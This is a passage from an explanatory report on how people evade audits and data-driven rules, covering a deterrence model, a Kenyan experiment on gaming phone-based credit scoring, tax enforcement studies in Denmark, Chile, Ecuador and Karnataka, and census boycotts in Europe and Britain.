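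It could also lower the cost of earning the qualification honestly. If a shorter course cut that cost from 0.6 to 0.45, the threshold would return to 20 per cent even with the cheaper fakes. AI might help too, for example by filling in forms from records the person has agreed to share. In this model, reducing the cost of complying has the same effect as increasing the cost of faking by the same amount, though debates about fraud tend to concentrate on catching people.

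### Why some evasion may be worth tolerating

To forecast how many people will evade, we need to know how many have each threshold. Imagine 1,000 applicants who would all fake their savings if nobody checked. They have Colin's original costs of 0.6 and 0.2, but they differ in what they lose if caught. Three hundred would lose 4, perhaps because a fraud record would end their careers, and 500 would lose 2. The other 200 would lose only the loan, worth 1, because they have no money for a fine and no reputation to protect. The three groups' thresholds are 10, 20 and 40 per cent, respectively.

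Suppose that each faker deterred saves the lender £1,000 and that each percentage point of detection costs £20,000.

| Detection rate | People still faking | Saving from this step | Cost of this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | – | – |
| 10% | 700 | £300,000 | £200,000 |
| 20% | 200 | £500,000 | £200,000 |
| 40% | 0 | £200,000 | £400,000 |

The lender should stop at 20 per cent and accept 200 fakers. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove more generally that when people differ in what they stand to lose, a uniform detection rate deters those with the most to lose, and going after the rest may cost more than it saves. Remaining evasion therefore doesn't by itself mean that the audits have failed.

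The number of people caught is a poor measure of success here. At 10 per cent detection the lender catches about 70 of its 700 fakers, and at 20 per cent it catches about 40 of 200. A manager whose target is the number of frauds detected would prefer the system with 10 per cent detection, even though 500 more people fake under it.

An operator could easily use this result as an excuse, since it can call any amount of evasion optimal afterward. An overseer can guard against this by asking the operator before launch how many people it expects to evade, and what costs and losses that estimate is based on.

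### False accusations and harsh penalties

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also study a simplified case in which audits wrongly flag some honest people. Qualified applicants don't need to make any effort, while unqualified ones have no honest way to qualify and must choose between faking and giving up. They all give up once the detection rate reaches 40 per cent. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and audits flag honest people at a tenth of the rate at which they catch fakers. At the 40 per cent threshold, the lender wrongly accuses 24 honest applicants. Doubling the detection rate to 80 per cent raises that number to 48 and deters nobody new, because every faker had already given up.

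If false accusations become frequent enough, or the loss from them large enough, honest people leave too. In this example, that can't happen with a loss of 2. With a loss of 20, a detection rate of 4 per cent would deter the fakers, but a rate above 50 per cent would also make honest people leave, because they would face more than a 5 per cent chance of losing 20 for an acceptance worth 1.

The turning point is this sharp only because all the unqualified applicants share one threshold. Among the 1,000 people in the table, going from 20 to 40 per cent would still deter 200 fakers, and the lender would have to weigh that against the extra false accusations. Even then, once most would-be fakers have stopped, each further increase tends to deter fewer people, while the number of honest people at risk stays the same.

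Colin responds only to the chance of detection multiplied by the loss, so a 20 per cent chance of losing 2 deters him as much as a 4 per cent chance of losing 10. If the harm of false accusations falls only on the people wrongly accused, the operator will prefer the harsher penalty, because checks cost money and fewer checks mean fewer mistakes to deal with. But if the harm to each wrongly accused person grows faster than the penalty, society is better off with more detection and milder penalties.

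In the model, the penalty that is best for society doesn't depend on how tempting the fake is. So when AI makes faking easier, the right response is to raise detection from 20 to 27.5 per cent and keep Colin's loss at 2, rather than raise his loss to 2.75. However, the model includes the financial cost of checks but not their intrusion on privacy, and a person who minds being checked might reasonably accept somewhat harsher penalties in return for fewer checks.

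### Measuring the cost of changing one's data: the Kenyan experiment

Colin's costs are invented. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) set out to find real ones in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* by paying people in Nairobi to try to fool an algorithm. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how each person used the phone, though not the content of calls or messages. The app imitated those that lend money based on such data, from which about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they gave out rewards instead.

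In some weeks participants did not have to do anything, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. These weeks showed how easily people could change each behaviour. Finally, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use led it to classify them as, say, high earners. Some participants learned only the goal, while others saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn.

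The researchers assume that the first few extra actions are easy and that each further one is harder. If *c* measures how quickly the difficulty grows and *r* is the reward for each action, a person takes *r* / *c* extra actions. The table uses values of *c* from the revised paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025).

| Behaviour | Estimated *c* | Extra per week for a reward of one US cent each |
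|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | about 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | about 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | about 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | about 1 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | about 0.2 |

The pattern makes sense because texts are cheap, calls cost more, and getting many different people to write takes their cooperation. In direct measurements, the number of texts sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people called during working hours, though this ratio is rough because the estimate for texts has a wide margin of error. Complex measures, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were harder to shift than simple counts. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour about twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

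The researchers then compared a standard rule with their own "strategy-robust" rule. The standard rule used whatever had best predicted income, or another characteristic, in the weeks without rewards. The strategy-robust rule also accounted for how people would respond. For income, it put almost three-quarters less weight on texts sent than the standard rule did, no weight on texts received, and nearly the same weight on calls.

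### What publishing the rule cost

In the 2020 results, publishing the standard rules increased their average error by about 23 per cent. The published robust rules had an error about 8 per cent higher than the standard rules had when kept secret. In the 2025 revision, which pools more of the characteristics that the app tried to guess, the first increase is still 23 per cent, but the second is 9.3 per cent, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. For income alone, the difference between the two published sets of rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

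All these percentages describe weak rules, because phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in people's incomes. A rule that accurate data could make much more precise might lose more precision when people manipulate the data. The experiment also ran before people had AI assistants that could explain a formula or send the texts for them.

The researchers' model predicted that publishing the robust rules would raise their error by 9.8 per cent, which was very close to what happened. It also predicted that the error of the standard rules, once published, would reach $7.78 a week, more than double its level without gaming, but the actual figure was $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is better at ranking rules than at predicting exactly how badly an easily gamed rule will perform. An overseer should probably use such forecasts to choose between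 designs, and treat the predicted number of evaders as a rough guide.

Secrecy worked in the short run. Participants who knew the goal but not the rule changed their behaviour in the wrong direction more often than the right one. For example, the point estimates suggest that people pretending to be high earners sent more texts, although high earners send fewer. But in practice, people discover secret rules. The revised paper recounts a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who worked out a phone lender's rule over several months and then took $30,000 in a day. Secrecy can delay evasion, but an operator that relies on it doesn't know how long the delay will last, and people can't easily challenge a decision if they don't know how the operator made it.

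Many operators try to keep up by retraining the rule on recent data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a deliberately extreme case in which this fails. Each new rule shifted weight to whatever people had not yet manipulated, people adjusted their behavior, and the next rule shifted the weight back. Every rule fit its training data so well that an auditor who tested it only on past records would have passed it, but it made terrible decisions when put to use.

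Later work has mostly been theoretical. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study common statistical methods that shrink the weights in a rule to make it more reliable. These methods give biased predictions when the original data are honest but people later manipulate theirs. The 2025 revision still describes the Kenyan trial as, to its authors' knowledge, the first to test such rules on people with a real incentive to manipulate them.

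An agency that can't run an experiment could ask people how hard each item would be to change. In 2020, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight reported a correlation of 0.75 between such guesses and the difficulty measured by experiment, but their revised paper gives 0.30. The guesses may still be useful. In simulations in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), using them to design a rule for predicting income gave about four-fifths of the improvement that the experimental measurements gave, but using them for a rule to predict intelligence gave no improvement.

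Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover on real welfare programmes in Colombia. After local officials learned the formula that decided who was eligible for social programmes, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. There were also anecdotes of families hiding their assets and "borrowing and lending children". The manipulation was much larger than anything in Kenya, where a week's reward was a few dollars. It also involved officials, who could have an interest in the result and, unlike an applicant, might alter many people's records, so a forecast that considers only the people being assessed would miss them.

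### What the audit model leaves out

The model assumes that people know the true detection rate, but they respond to what they believe it is. If Colin thinks the lender catches 5 per cent of fakes when it catches 40, he will fake and probably regret it. If he thinks it catches everyone, he will comply however few checks it makes. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also assume a single encounter with no appeals, so people can't learn from a neighbour who got away with it or overturn a false accusation. The model also ignores conscience, though plenty of people would earn the qualification even if faking were free. That omission alone probably makes its estimate of the number of fakers too high in many settings.

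It also assumes that a big lie is no easier to spot than a small one. Suppose the lender catches a full-sized fake 40 per cent of the time but a half-sized one only 10 per cent. Colin could inflate both his savings and his income by half as much, and the lender would catch at least one of the lies 19 per cent of the time. If income were as easy to fake as savings, his total cost would be 0.2 + 0.38 = 0.58, just below the 0.6 for honesty, so checks that deter one large lie would fail to deter two small ones.

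Perhaps the model's most serious omission is that some people withdraw because they fear the record itself, as Colin did when he didn't claim his disability benefit. In the model, honest people leave only if complying is too burdensome or the operator wrongly accuses too many of them. We can add this fear to the loan example by supposing that applying, whether honestly or not, lowers the applicant's payoff by another 0.5 because he worries about where his data will go.

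| Value to Colin of each option | No fear of being recorded | Fear cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Applying honestly | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Faking his savings, 5% detection | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Faking his savings, 40% detection | 1 − 1.0 = 0 | −0.5 |
| Staying away | 0 | 0 |

An honest application is now worth −0.1 to him, so if he isn't willing to lie, he stays away. Raising the detection rate won't bring him back, because it doesn't change the value of an honest application. If he is willing to lie, he will fake his savings if the detection rate is below 15 per cent and stay away if it is higher.

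At 40 per cent detection, the lender therefore sees one fewer false claim whether or not Colin is afraid, but he becomes an honest customer if he isn't afraid and leaves if he is. To get him back, the lender would have to reduce his fear below 0.4, for example with a firewall he believes in, or cut the cost of the honest route below 0.5.

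## Learning from tax enforcement and informal trade

The audit model predicts that people will be honest only where checks are likely. Tax is the best place to test this because tax authorities can often check what people declare against third-party data. Some authorities have also chosen at random whom to audit or warn, which helps separate the effect of monitoring from other reasons for honesty.

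### Denmark: who else reports the income

In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited the 2007 returns of a randomly chosen half, without warning, but not the other half. The next year it told each person, in both halves, that the chance of an audit of their new return was zero, 50 per cent or 100 per cent.

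NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that people evaded roughly 37 per cent of income when the tax authority had only the taxpayer's word for it, but between 0.2 and 0.9 per cent, depending on the type of income, when a third party had also reported it. Self-reported income was only about 5 per cent of all income but accounted for 87 per cent of the evasion that auditors detected.

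Kleven and colleagues conclude that evasion is low in rich countries mainly because third-party reports make cheating difficult, and less because people are reluctant to cheat. The comparison between types of income isn't an experiment, because although the authority chose whom to audit at random, nobody was randomly assigned to earn a wage or run a business. People who are willing to cheat may prefer work that lets them. The audit warnings are better evidence on this point because the authority assigned them at random, and they led people to declare more self-reported income.

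### Chile: receipts between firms

Value added tax (VAT) gives firms a reason to report on one another. A Chilean bakery that buys flour for 1,000 pesos and sells bread for 3,000 owes 19 per cent of the difference, but it needs the mill's receipt to deduct the flour. That receipt also records the mill's sale. The bakery's customers can't deduct anything, so they have no reason to ask for a receipt, and the bakery can more easily hide those sales.

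*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested whether receipts make firms more honest. Working with Pomeranz, the Chilean tax authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms to say it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms received no letter. The letter raised the median firm's declared VAT by 7.6 per cent over the next four months, and the effect faded to nothing after about 15 months. A letter about the tax authority's website had no such effect, so hearing from the authority wasn't enough to make firms declare more.

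Pomeranz then looked at 133,156 firms that sold both to other firms and to consumers. The letter increased by 1.33 percentage points the share of firms that declared higher consumer sales than a year earlier. For sales to other firms, the increase was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. If firms had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, the threat of an audit should have had more effect on sales to other firms, where a buyer's receipt could expose them. The small change suggests that firms had already been reporting most of those sales. Firms might instead have thought the letter was about consumer sales, but those Pomeranz tested it on beforehand didn't seem to read it that way.

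In a second experiment, the authority chose 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and warned a random half of them about a coming audit. Because of an earthquake and other delays, it audited only about 27 per cent of the 5,600. Among the audited firms, the share of suppliers who declared more VAT than a year earlier was about four percentage points higher for firms that had been warned. The warning had no noticeable effect on their customers' VAT. This fits the incentives, because a firm expecting an audit wants proper receipts for what it buys, and its suppliers then have to declare those sales.

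Most Chilean firms never sent their receipts to the tax authority, which could see them only during an audit. An operator may therefore not need to collect all the data in advance, if people believe the operator could check it. But the same receipt system already covered the suspected firms and their suppliers, and it did little to stop them evading tax until the authority threatened an audit.

### Ecuador: the costs that rose with revenue

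Ecuador's tax authority had data to check companies' declared revenue but struggled to make its threats credible. In 2011 and 2012 it sent almost 8,000 notices to companies that had declared less revenue than the figure it had compiled from customers' purchase records, card sales, customs and banks. It asked each company to correct an old return. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found in *Dodging the Taxman* that only 11 to 19 per cent did so, depending on the year of the return.

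Some notices never arrived, and about 7 per cent of the emails in the later rounds bounced. But most companies simply didn't respond. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a company for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which it couldn't afford to do on this scale. Companies that had already been detected therefore still faced a low expected penalty, because they were unlikely to be punished.

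The companies that responded corrected the number the authority could see. When the notice stated the authority's revenue figure, companies that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between that figure and their own, and more than a third of those filing a correction matched the figure exactly. When the notice mentioned a gap without giving the amount, they raised reported revenue by only 36 cents per dollar. But they also declared 96 cents more in costs for every extra dollar of revenue.

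The sample notice that Carrillo and colleagues reproduce illustrates why. It lists declared revenue of $190,500 and an official figure of $255,300. Suppose the company had declared costs of $180,000. Ecuadorian companies gave 15 per cent of their profit to employees and paid 25 per cent tax on the rest, so tax came to 21.25 per cent of total profit.

| | Original return | Revenue corrected, costs unchanged | Revenue corrected, costs raised too |
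|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $190,500 | $255,300 | $255,300 |
| Costs | $180,000 | $180,000 | $242,208 |
| Profit | $10,500 | $75,300 | $13,092 |
| Tax | $2,231 | $16,001 | $2,782 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 5.5% | 29.5% | 5.1% |

The company reports higher costs, so it settles the discrepancy for $551 in extra tax instead of $13,770. Its profit rate also stays about the same. Tax staff told the researchers they relied heavily on this rate when choosing whom to audit, and many owners and accountants said they watched it carefully. The authority had third-party data on some costs but not all, so it couldn't tell an invented expense from a real one without sending an inspector.

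Some of the added costs were probably real. About a quarter of all company returns declared lower costs than third parties had reported, perhaps because a company that looks small attracts less attention. But honest corrections can't easily explain the whole pattern. More than a quarter of the notified companies had originally declared no revenue, and the item that companies raised most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is especially hard to check.

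The notices brought in about $2 million in tax. If the companies that corrected their returns in the last two rounds had increased their declared revenue to the official figure and changed nothing else, they would have owed around $23 million more. If every company notified in those rounds had done the same, the total would have been $193 million. An official who reported only the rise in declared revenue could have called the programme a success.

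Another drawback of telling companies the official figure was that they could satisfy the authority by matching it exactly and hide any revenue above it. True revenue was often higher because the figure included few cash sales to consumers. But companies made smaller corrections when the authority withheld the figure, so disclosure still seems better, provided the authority doesn't treat an exact match as proof of honesty.

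### Karnataka: payment records and the return to cash

The notices in Ecuador covered past years, so companies could no longer change what others had reported about them. People who expect future monitoring can also change what others report about them, as shopkeepers in the Indian state of Karnataka did in July 2025.

Many of them took payment through UPI, India's instant payment system, which moves money between bank accounts when a customer scans a QR code. The government had promoted it to small vendors as a route into the formal economy. Traders must register for the goods and services tax (GST), India's form of VAT, if their yearly turnover exceeds 4 million rupees for goods (a little under $50,000) or 2 million for services. Sellers of exempt goods such as vegetables and milk don't have to register. The state's tax department obtained records going back to 2021–22 from the payment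 companies PhonePe and Paytm, looked for unregistered traders above those limits, and sent them notices in early July.

One notice went to Shankargouda Hadimani, who sells vegetables near a school in Haveri. It demanded 2.9 million rupees because he had received 16.3 million through UPI over four years, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka*. That is almost exactly 18 per cent of those receipts, the rate the early notices used. A registered small trader can pay 1 per cent, but not on sales made before registering. Hadimani said he owed nothing because vegetables are exempt, and officials told him they would withdraw the notice if he could prove it.

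The matching was simple, and the department couldn't see what a payment was for. Traders complained that the department had counted loans and money from relatives as sales. Officers asked for several years of purchase bills and bank statements, which many small businesses didn't have.

By 17 July, traders were refusing UPI payments and an official had publicly asked them to keep accepting them, according to PTI's *Commercial Taxes dept urges traders not to stop receiving payments through UPI* (2025). By 19 July, vendors in KR Market, one of Bengaluru's busiest wholesale markets, had put up handwritten signs saying they didn't accept UPI. Bakeries, juice shops, meat sellers and autorickshaw drivers also began returning to cash. Trade associations called for a boycott of UPI and a strike on 25 July, and on 23 July tea and coffee vendors stopped selling milk-based drinks for the day.

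That same day the chief minister, Siddaramaiah, met the traders. PTI's *GST notice row Won't pursue cases 2-3 years old assures CM* reported that the state would not pursue arrears from the past two to three years if traders registered and paid from then on, and that it would not tax sellers of exempt goods even if they had received a notice. Most associations called off the strike. A workers' group, the Karnataka Karmika Parishat, said that the government had left it out of the meeting and that it would strike anyway.

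Switching to cash was displacement for a baker hiding taxable sales, but a chilling effect for a vegetable seller who owed nothing and feared another notice. Both could have put up the same sign, so a count of the signs would not distinguish the two effects.

### How many notices there were

Reports of the number differ by more than a factor of two.

| Source | Reported number |
|---|---|
| Press report of 14 July | some 14,000 traders |
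| Deputy chief minister, about a week later | "could be about 14,000" notices |
| The Hindu, 22 July | over 10,000 businesses |
| The News Minute | nearly 9,000 notices |
| Deccan Herald | around 7,000 vendors |
| Tax department, 23 July | around 6,000 notices |

Taxo's *Using UPI data, government cracks down on un-registered traders* (2025) gives the first figure. Taxo's *State and Centre have to agree on reprieve for small traders* (2025) gives the next two, and Deccan Herald's *GST notices sent to 7,000 unregistered vendors across Karnataka* gives the 7,000. PTI attributed the lowest figure to the department.

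The department also said that the number of people who had received notices was less than 10 per cent of the number of small traders registered under the 1 per cent scheme, according to Taxo's *UPI or no UPI, traders must pay GST, say authorities* (2025). A2Z Taxcorp put the number of these traders at 98,915. If both figures are right, fewer than about 9,900 people had received a notice, so 14,000 can't be the number of people.

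The figure of about 14,000 might count notices rather than traders. The records covered four tax years, so 6,000 traders with notices for two or three of those years would produce about that many. Or the early reports may have counted everyone the software flagged, including traders the department hadn't yet contacted. Both explanations are guesses. Around 6,000 is the best-supported figure for notices sent by 23 July, but an overseer would want separate counts of people flagged, people notified, notices sent and notices withdrawn. Without the number withdrawn, nobody can work out how many were false positives.

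### The tax department's defence

The department had a good legal case. Traders above the threshold have to register however their customers pay, and UPI only made some of them visible. Meera Suresh Pandit, a joint commissioner, said in PTI's *GST notices based on UPI transaction* that officials can't identify every unregistered trader individually, and that payment records were a reliable way to find likely cases. Siddaramaiah pointed out that more than 40 per cent of transactions in the state were digital. Most small traders in the 1 per cent scheme were already paying, so a shop that stayed unregistered had an advantage over competitors who obeyed the law. The tax also pays for public services.

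Pandit also said that the notices were not final demands. The department would send three reminders, visit if necessary and drop the case if the goods were exempt. The final bill could be lower than the notice stated but never higher. Officials said in A2Z Taxcorp's *Vendors voice concerns as GST registration rules tighten in Karnataka* that giving up UPI wouldn't help traders with past years, because the department already had the UPI records for those years.

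This answers the charge that the department acted unlawfully, but it doesn't justify billing a vegetable seller for 18 per cent of four years' receipts before asking what he sold. Sajjanraj Mehta, an activist for traders, accepted that the department could use the data but objected to "the suddenness and lack of clarity". After the outcry, the department changed the notices to state the UPI total and the duty to register, without an estimated bill. It could have sent that version first at little extra expense.

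A trader can't erase his past UPI payments, but that gives him no reason to keep adding to the record. The research arm of the State Bank of India warned that aggressive scrutiny could push small firms back into the cash economy, according to PTI's *GST enforcement should be balanced with sensitivity* (2025).

### Did the vendors stay with cash?

Even in July 2025 the switch was partial. Mehta described hesitation in markets and grocery shops but said that digital payments remained strong in urban areas with tech-savvy customers. *No UPI, Only Cash*, a policy commentary the Takshashila Institution published that August, mentions that some traders lost sales after refusing UPI, which would have given them a reason to accept it again.

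Registration figures since then don't settle the question. GST registrations across India rose from 15.9 million at the end of 2025 to 16.7 million in June 2026, according to BDO India's *Nearly 8 lakh GST registrations in 6 months, UP leads the way* (2026). But a simplified scheme introduced in November 2025 had made registering much quicker, and new invoicing rules gave small suppliers another reason to join. The national total also doesn't show what Karnataka's vendors did, and a vendor who registers may still take some of his sales in cash.

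Total UPI payments in Karnataka would be a poor test too, because they could keep rising as more customers and large shops use the system. A better test would be to compare small Karnataka merchants who were near the threshold in June 2025 with similar merchants in a state that sent no such notices, and track both groups over time. If many of the Karnataka merchants now report UPI receipts just under 4 million rupees, they have probably moved only the excess into cash.

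The use of cash can also spread along a supply chain. A shop that hides its sales has less need for receipts from its suppliers, who can then hide their own sales. This is the reverse of the effect in the Chilean experiment, and it is one way monitoring can enlarge the informal economy (paid work and trade that people don't register with or report to the state). It is not known whether this happened in Karnataka.

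### When software chooses whom to audit

Two months after the protests, Karnataka's tax commissioner told a meeting that his department was building software to select taxpayers for enforcement with "minimum human intervention". The software would use risk indicators to flag people, and he asked central government officials to share the indicators they used (Office of the Principal Chief Commissioner of Central Tax, Bengaluru Zone, *Minutes of the State Co-ordination Committee Meeting*, 2025).

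The commissioner also described a recent drive against firms that exist mainly to create false tax credits. A dedicated team flagged suspicious firms, inspectors visited them within 48 hours, and around 90 per cent turned out not to be genuine. In two to three weeks, the drive blocked about 1 billion rupees in false credits. This suggests that risk scoring can work well when the offence leaves a distinctive pattern and someone checks quickly. The figures don't show how many fake firms the team missed. Roughly one flagged firm in ten was genuine, so if software can suspend a registration before anyone visits, it could suspend genuine firms.

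India has already automated one such penalty. In November 2025, its tax system began suspending the registration of traders who fail to supply bank details and restoring it once they do, according to the GST Council's *Newsletter November 2025* (2025). That month, the system also began copying certain sales from traders' invoice records into their returns, where traders can't edit them. This prevents traders from declaring different figures in the two records, but both figures still come from the trader, so sales that were never invoiced stay hidden.

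The minutes contain a hint of how people respond to risk scoring. The commissioner said that many traders registered one kind of business but dealt in other goods, and he wanted inspectors to consider visiting those who had left out goods associated with evasion. Some had presumably changed their business, but others may have known which answers would attract an inspector. Ecuador's companies, which watched their profit rates closely, had likewise worked out part of the authority's confidential selection method.

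The three experiments suggest where AI selection will help, but none of them tested it, so they can't show how much it deters. Better software could detect that a company's costs rose by the same amount as its revenue and flag that company for inspection first. It can't determine whether a consultant named on an invoice did any work, or detect a cash sale that nobody recorded. Selection can also serve different goals. Pomeranz and her colleagues used the Chilean letters to find out which firms respond most to the threat of an audit. An authority that targets those firms may raise more money than one that targets the firms most likely to cheat, but it may also leave the most stubborn cheats alone.

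### Finding the cheapest unmonitored margin

Economists use the word "margin" for anything a person can adjust. Before approving a programme, an overseer should ask which unmonitored margin people could most easily adjust instead, and whether doing so would be easier than complying.

To evade tax, a Danish employee whose employer reports her wages would have to find another kind of work or persuade her employer to lie, so complying is easier for most people. A company in Ecuador only had to enter a larger number in another box on its tax return.

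A hypothetical sweet shop in Karnataka takes 4.5 million rupees a year, all through UPI. If it registers under the simple scheme, it will pay 1 per cent of that, or 45,000 rupees, in tax. To appear to be under the threshold, it has to move about 500,000 rupees of sales into cash. If a tenth of those sales are lost because customers go elsewhere, and the shop's profit margin is 20 per cent, it loses 10,000 rupees in profit, much less than the tax. It would still be breaking the law, because cash sales also count towards the threshold, but this wouldn't show up in the payment records.

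One possible remedy, by the same calculation, is to charge the shop 1 per cent only on sales above 4 million rupees. Its bill would then be 5,000 rupees, and registering would be cheaper than switching to cash as long as the paperwork took less than another 5,000 rupees' worth of effort. The state would lose 40,000 rupees a year from every similar shop that already pays, so it would need to know how many shops are hiding to tell whether the change would pay for itself.

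The other option is to close off the easiest way to evade, and the overseer should then repeat the question for the next easiest. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a government in Ecuador's position might allow companies to deduct only costs that are easy to verify. That would stop many of the invented expenses but also raise taxes for honest companies that buy from market traders who can't give them receipts.

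## Learning from censuses and biometric identity schemes

Ecuador's companies and Karnataka's traders could save tax by evading, but a household saves no money by staying out of a census, because its answers don't lead to a bill. People who refuse to take part, or who leave someone off the form, are often reacting to what they think the government might do with the answers later.

Records from biometric schemes, which identify people by fingerprints, irises or faces, are harder to interpret. Someone may be missing because they stayed away on purpose or because a scanner failed to read their fingerprint.

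### The Dutch census of 1971

The Dutch government planned a census for early 1971 with questions on subjects including religion, disability and income. People had to give their names so that officials could correct the answers against the population registry. The statistics office, CBS, would process the forms by computer for the first time. While the public was arguing about these plans, a government committee proposed a central register that would give every resident a number.

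Many people's fears went back to the German occupation. The journalist Martin van Amerongen reminded readers how smoothly the persecution of the Jews had run, thanks to the "well-oiled machine of our population registry". A protest committee said the census was unnecessary, because the registry already held excellent data and a sample survey could supply the rest. The director of CBS told the audience at a public meeting that the unrest was their own fault, and the newspapers thought his remark made things worse.

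Twenty-five organisations were calling for a boycott by January 1971. In February the government promised to delete details about vulnerable groups after six months, and not to prosecute children of Jews or Resistance fighters who refused to take part.

*1971*, CBS's own history of the census, reports that CBS received no data from almost 300,000 people, or 2.3 per cent of the population. Only about 23,000 of them, or 0.2 per cent of the population, had refused. Most of the others were not at home. Treating every missing form as a protest would have overestimated the boycott about thirteenfold. The late concessions may have kept the number of refusals down, though nobody can say by how much.

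The boycott did little damage to the data because CBS filled most of the gaps from municipal records. Those records didn't reliably include religion or occupation, so the boycott mostly harmed the data that CBS couldn't get elsewhere.

The political damage lasted much longer, despite a refusal rate of only 0.2 per cent. Vliegen's *From Census To Integrated Population Data Or Socio-Demographic Accounts* describes how the government postponed the next census, due in 1981, and later proposed to repeal the census law and combine registers with surveys instead. The Netherlands has not held a traditional census since. Linder's *The Dutch Virtual Census 2001* (2004) says that privacy concerns had made people less willing to take part, and that the new method was also considerably cheaper.

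For the 2001 census, CBS linked registers and sample surveys instead of sending out census forms. A 1996 law had given it access to the registers under strict conditions. CBS's *2001* reports zero non-response because nobody had to fill in a form. The protesters of 1971 had won their argument that the registers were sufficient. But they had also feared linked records, and the new method depends on linking them and gives people no form to refuse. It can also miss people who never registered, and there is no blank form to show that they are missing.

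### West Germany's two boycotts

The West German parliament approved a census law in March 1982 without controversy. Early the next year, a boycott movement spread across the country within weeks (Frohman, 2012). The planned form had questions about religion, nationality, income sources, qualifications, work and commuting, and a separate part covered people's homes and rents.

Many people were more worried about where the answers would go. The law allowed local officials to use them to correct the register of residents, and statistical offices to pass individual records, without names, to ministries and municipalities. It forbade officials to use information obtained either way against the person who had supplied it. But a student who lived in Berlin and was still registered at her parents' address had to trust that an official who noticed the discrepancy would only correct it.

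The government at first regarded the boycott as a police matter and its supporters as a radical fringe. But a survey for the interior ministry that autumn found that 45 per cent of people, and 31 per cent of those who supported the governing conservatives, disagreed that everyone should complete the form. Half of all respondents opposed the census because they feared misuse of their information. Dutch experience suggests that far fewer people would actually have refused to complete the form, but nobody can check, because the Federal Constitutional Court stopped the census two weeks before it was due to begin.

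In its final ruling, *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which lets people decide, in principle, who learns and uses their personal data. The state may restrict this right only for an overriding public interest, under a clear and proportionate law with safeguards on how officials carry it out.

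Applying this test, the judges upheld all the questions because the state needed the answers for planning. They rejected the complaint that the questions violated human dignity by cataloguing people's personalities. They struck down the register comparison and the transfers to ministries and municipalities, but allowed transfers for research without names and addresses. They attributed some of the public alarm to misconceptions about the census, and said the need to give people reliable information had been recognised too late.

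*Volkszählung 87 Datenschutz bei der Volkszählung* explains that a new census law dropped the register comparison, but a second boycott still followed in 1987. In a trial census in Stuttgart the year before, about 40 per cent of people had refused to cooperate fully, according to the Los Angeles Times' *West Germany Can’t Count on Citizenry at Census Time*. This could mean anything from skipping one question to refusing to take part at all, so the figure doesn't predict how many people would be missing from the real count. Refusers faced heavy fines, and many officials worried that people would fill in the form with false answers. For a statistician, false answers can be worse than refusals because they are harder to detect.

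The government had changed the law, but Frohman writes that it went on disparaging the concerns behind the first boycott and treated the second almost as terrorism. Police confiscated thousands of leaflets in Berlin, and a riot began hours later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Opponents of W. German Census Riot in Berlin, Causing Heavy Damage*.

The second boycott had less support than the first. The historian Andreas Wirsching, whose work Frohman discusses, thinks support fell because people had begun to accept computers. The court's safeguards could also explain it, and the two changes came too close together to separate their effects. Germany's 2011 census went ahead without major disruption.

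### Britain's poll tax and the missing million

Britain's poll tax, officially the community charge, was a flat charge on adults regardless of income. It began in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in 1990. Many councils drew up their lists of taxpayers from the electoral roll, so people could hide from the tax by staying off the roll, which meant losing their vote.

Ministers denied that this mattered, and in October 1990 Michael Portillo told Parliament that there was no reason why the tax "should have any implication for electoral registration" (Hansard, 1990). He may have been right about the law, but anyone who knew how their council had compiled its list had good reason to disagree.

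Waterhouse's *'Missing' 3.4 million voters put MPs at risk* reports that up to 3.4 million eligible people were missing from the 1991 roll in England and Wales, and that one in five in London had failed to register. Most of them can't have been hiding from the poll tax. Some people are always missing because they have moved house, forgotten to register or don't care about voting. Estimates of the number who deliberately left the roll because of the tax range from about 350,000, in IPPR's *Poll tax part 2*, to about 600,000.

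Even a number of that size can matter in a close election. Iain McLean and Jeremy Smith of the University of Warwick calculated that if the missing electors had voted in 1992, the Conservative majority would have been five instead of 21, The Independent reported. Their calculation relies on assumptions about how nonvoters would have voted.

The census of April 1991 is a more doubtful case. It missed more than a million people, about 2 per cent of the population. Many politicians and academics blamed the poll tax, but the census had no connection with the tax lists. Anyone who avoided the census because of the tax was mistaken, though understandably so after what had happened to the electoral roll. The census office told The Independent that it had found "no firm quantifiable evidence" that the tax had lowered the count, but a census adviser to the London boroughs was convinced that it explained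 a significant number of the missing.

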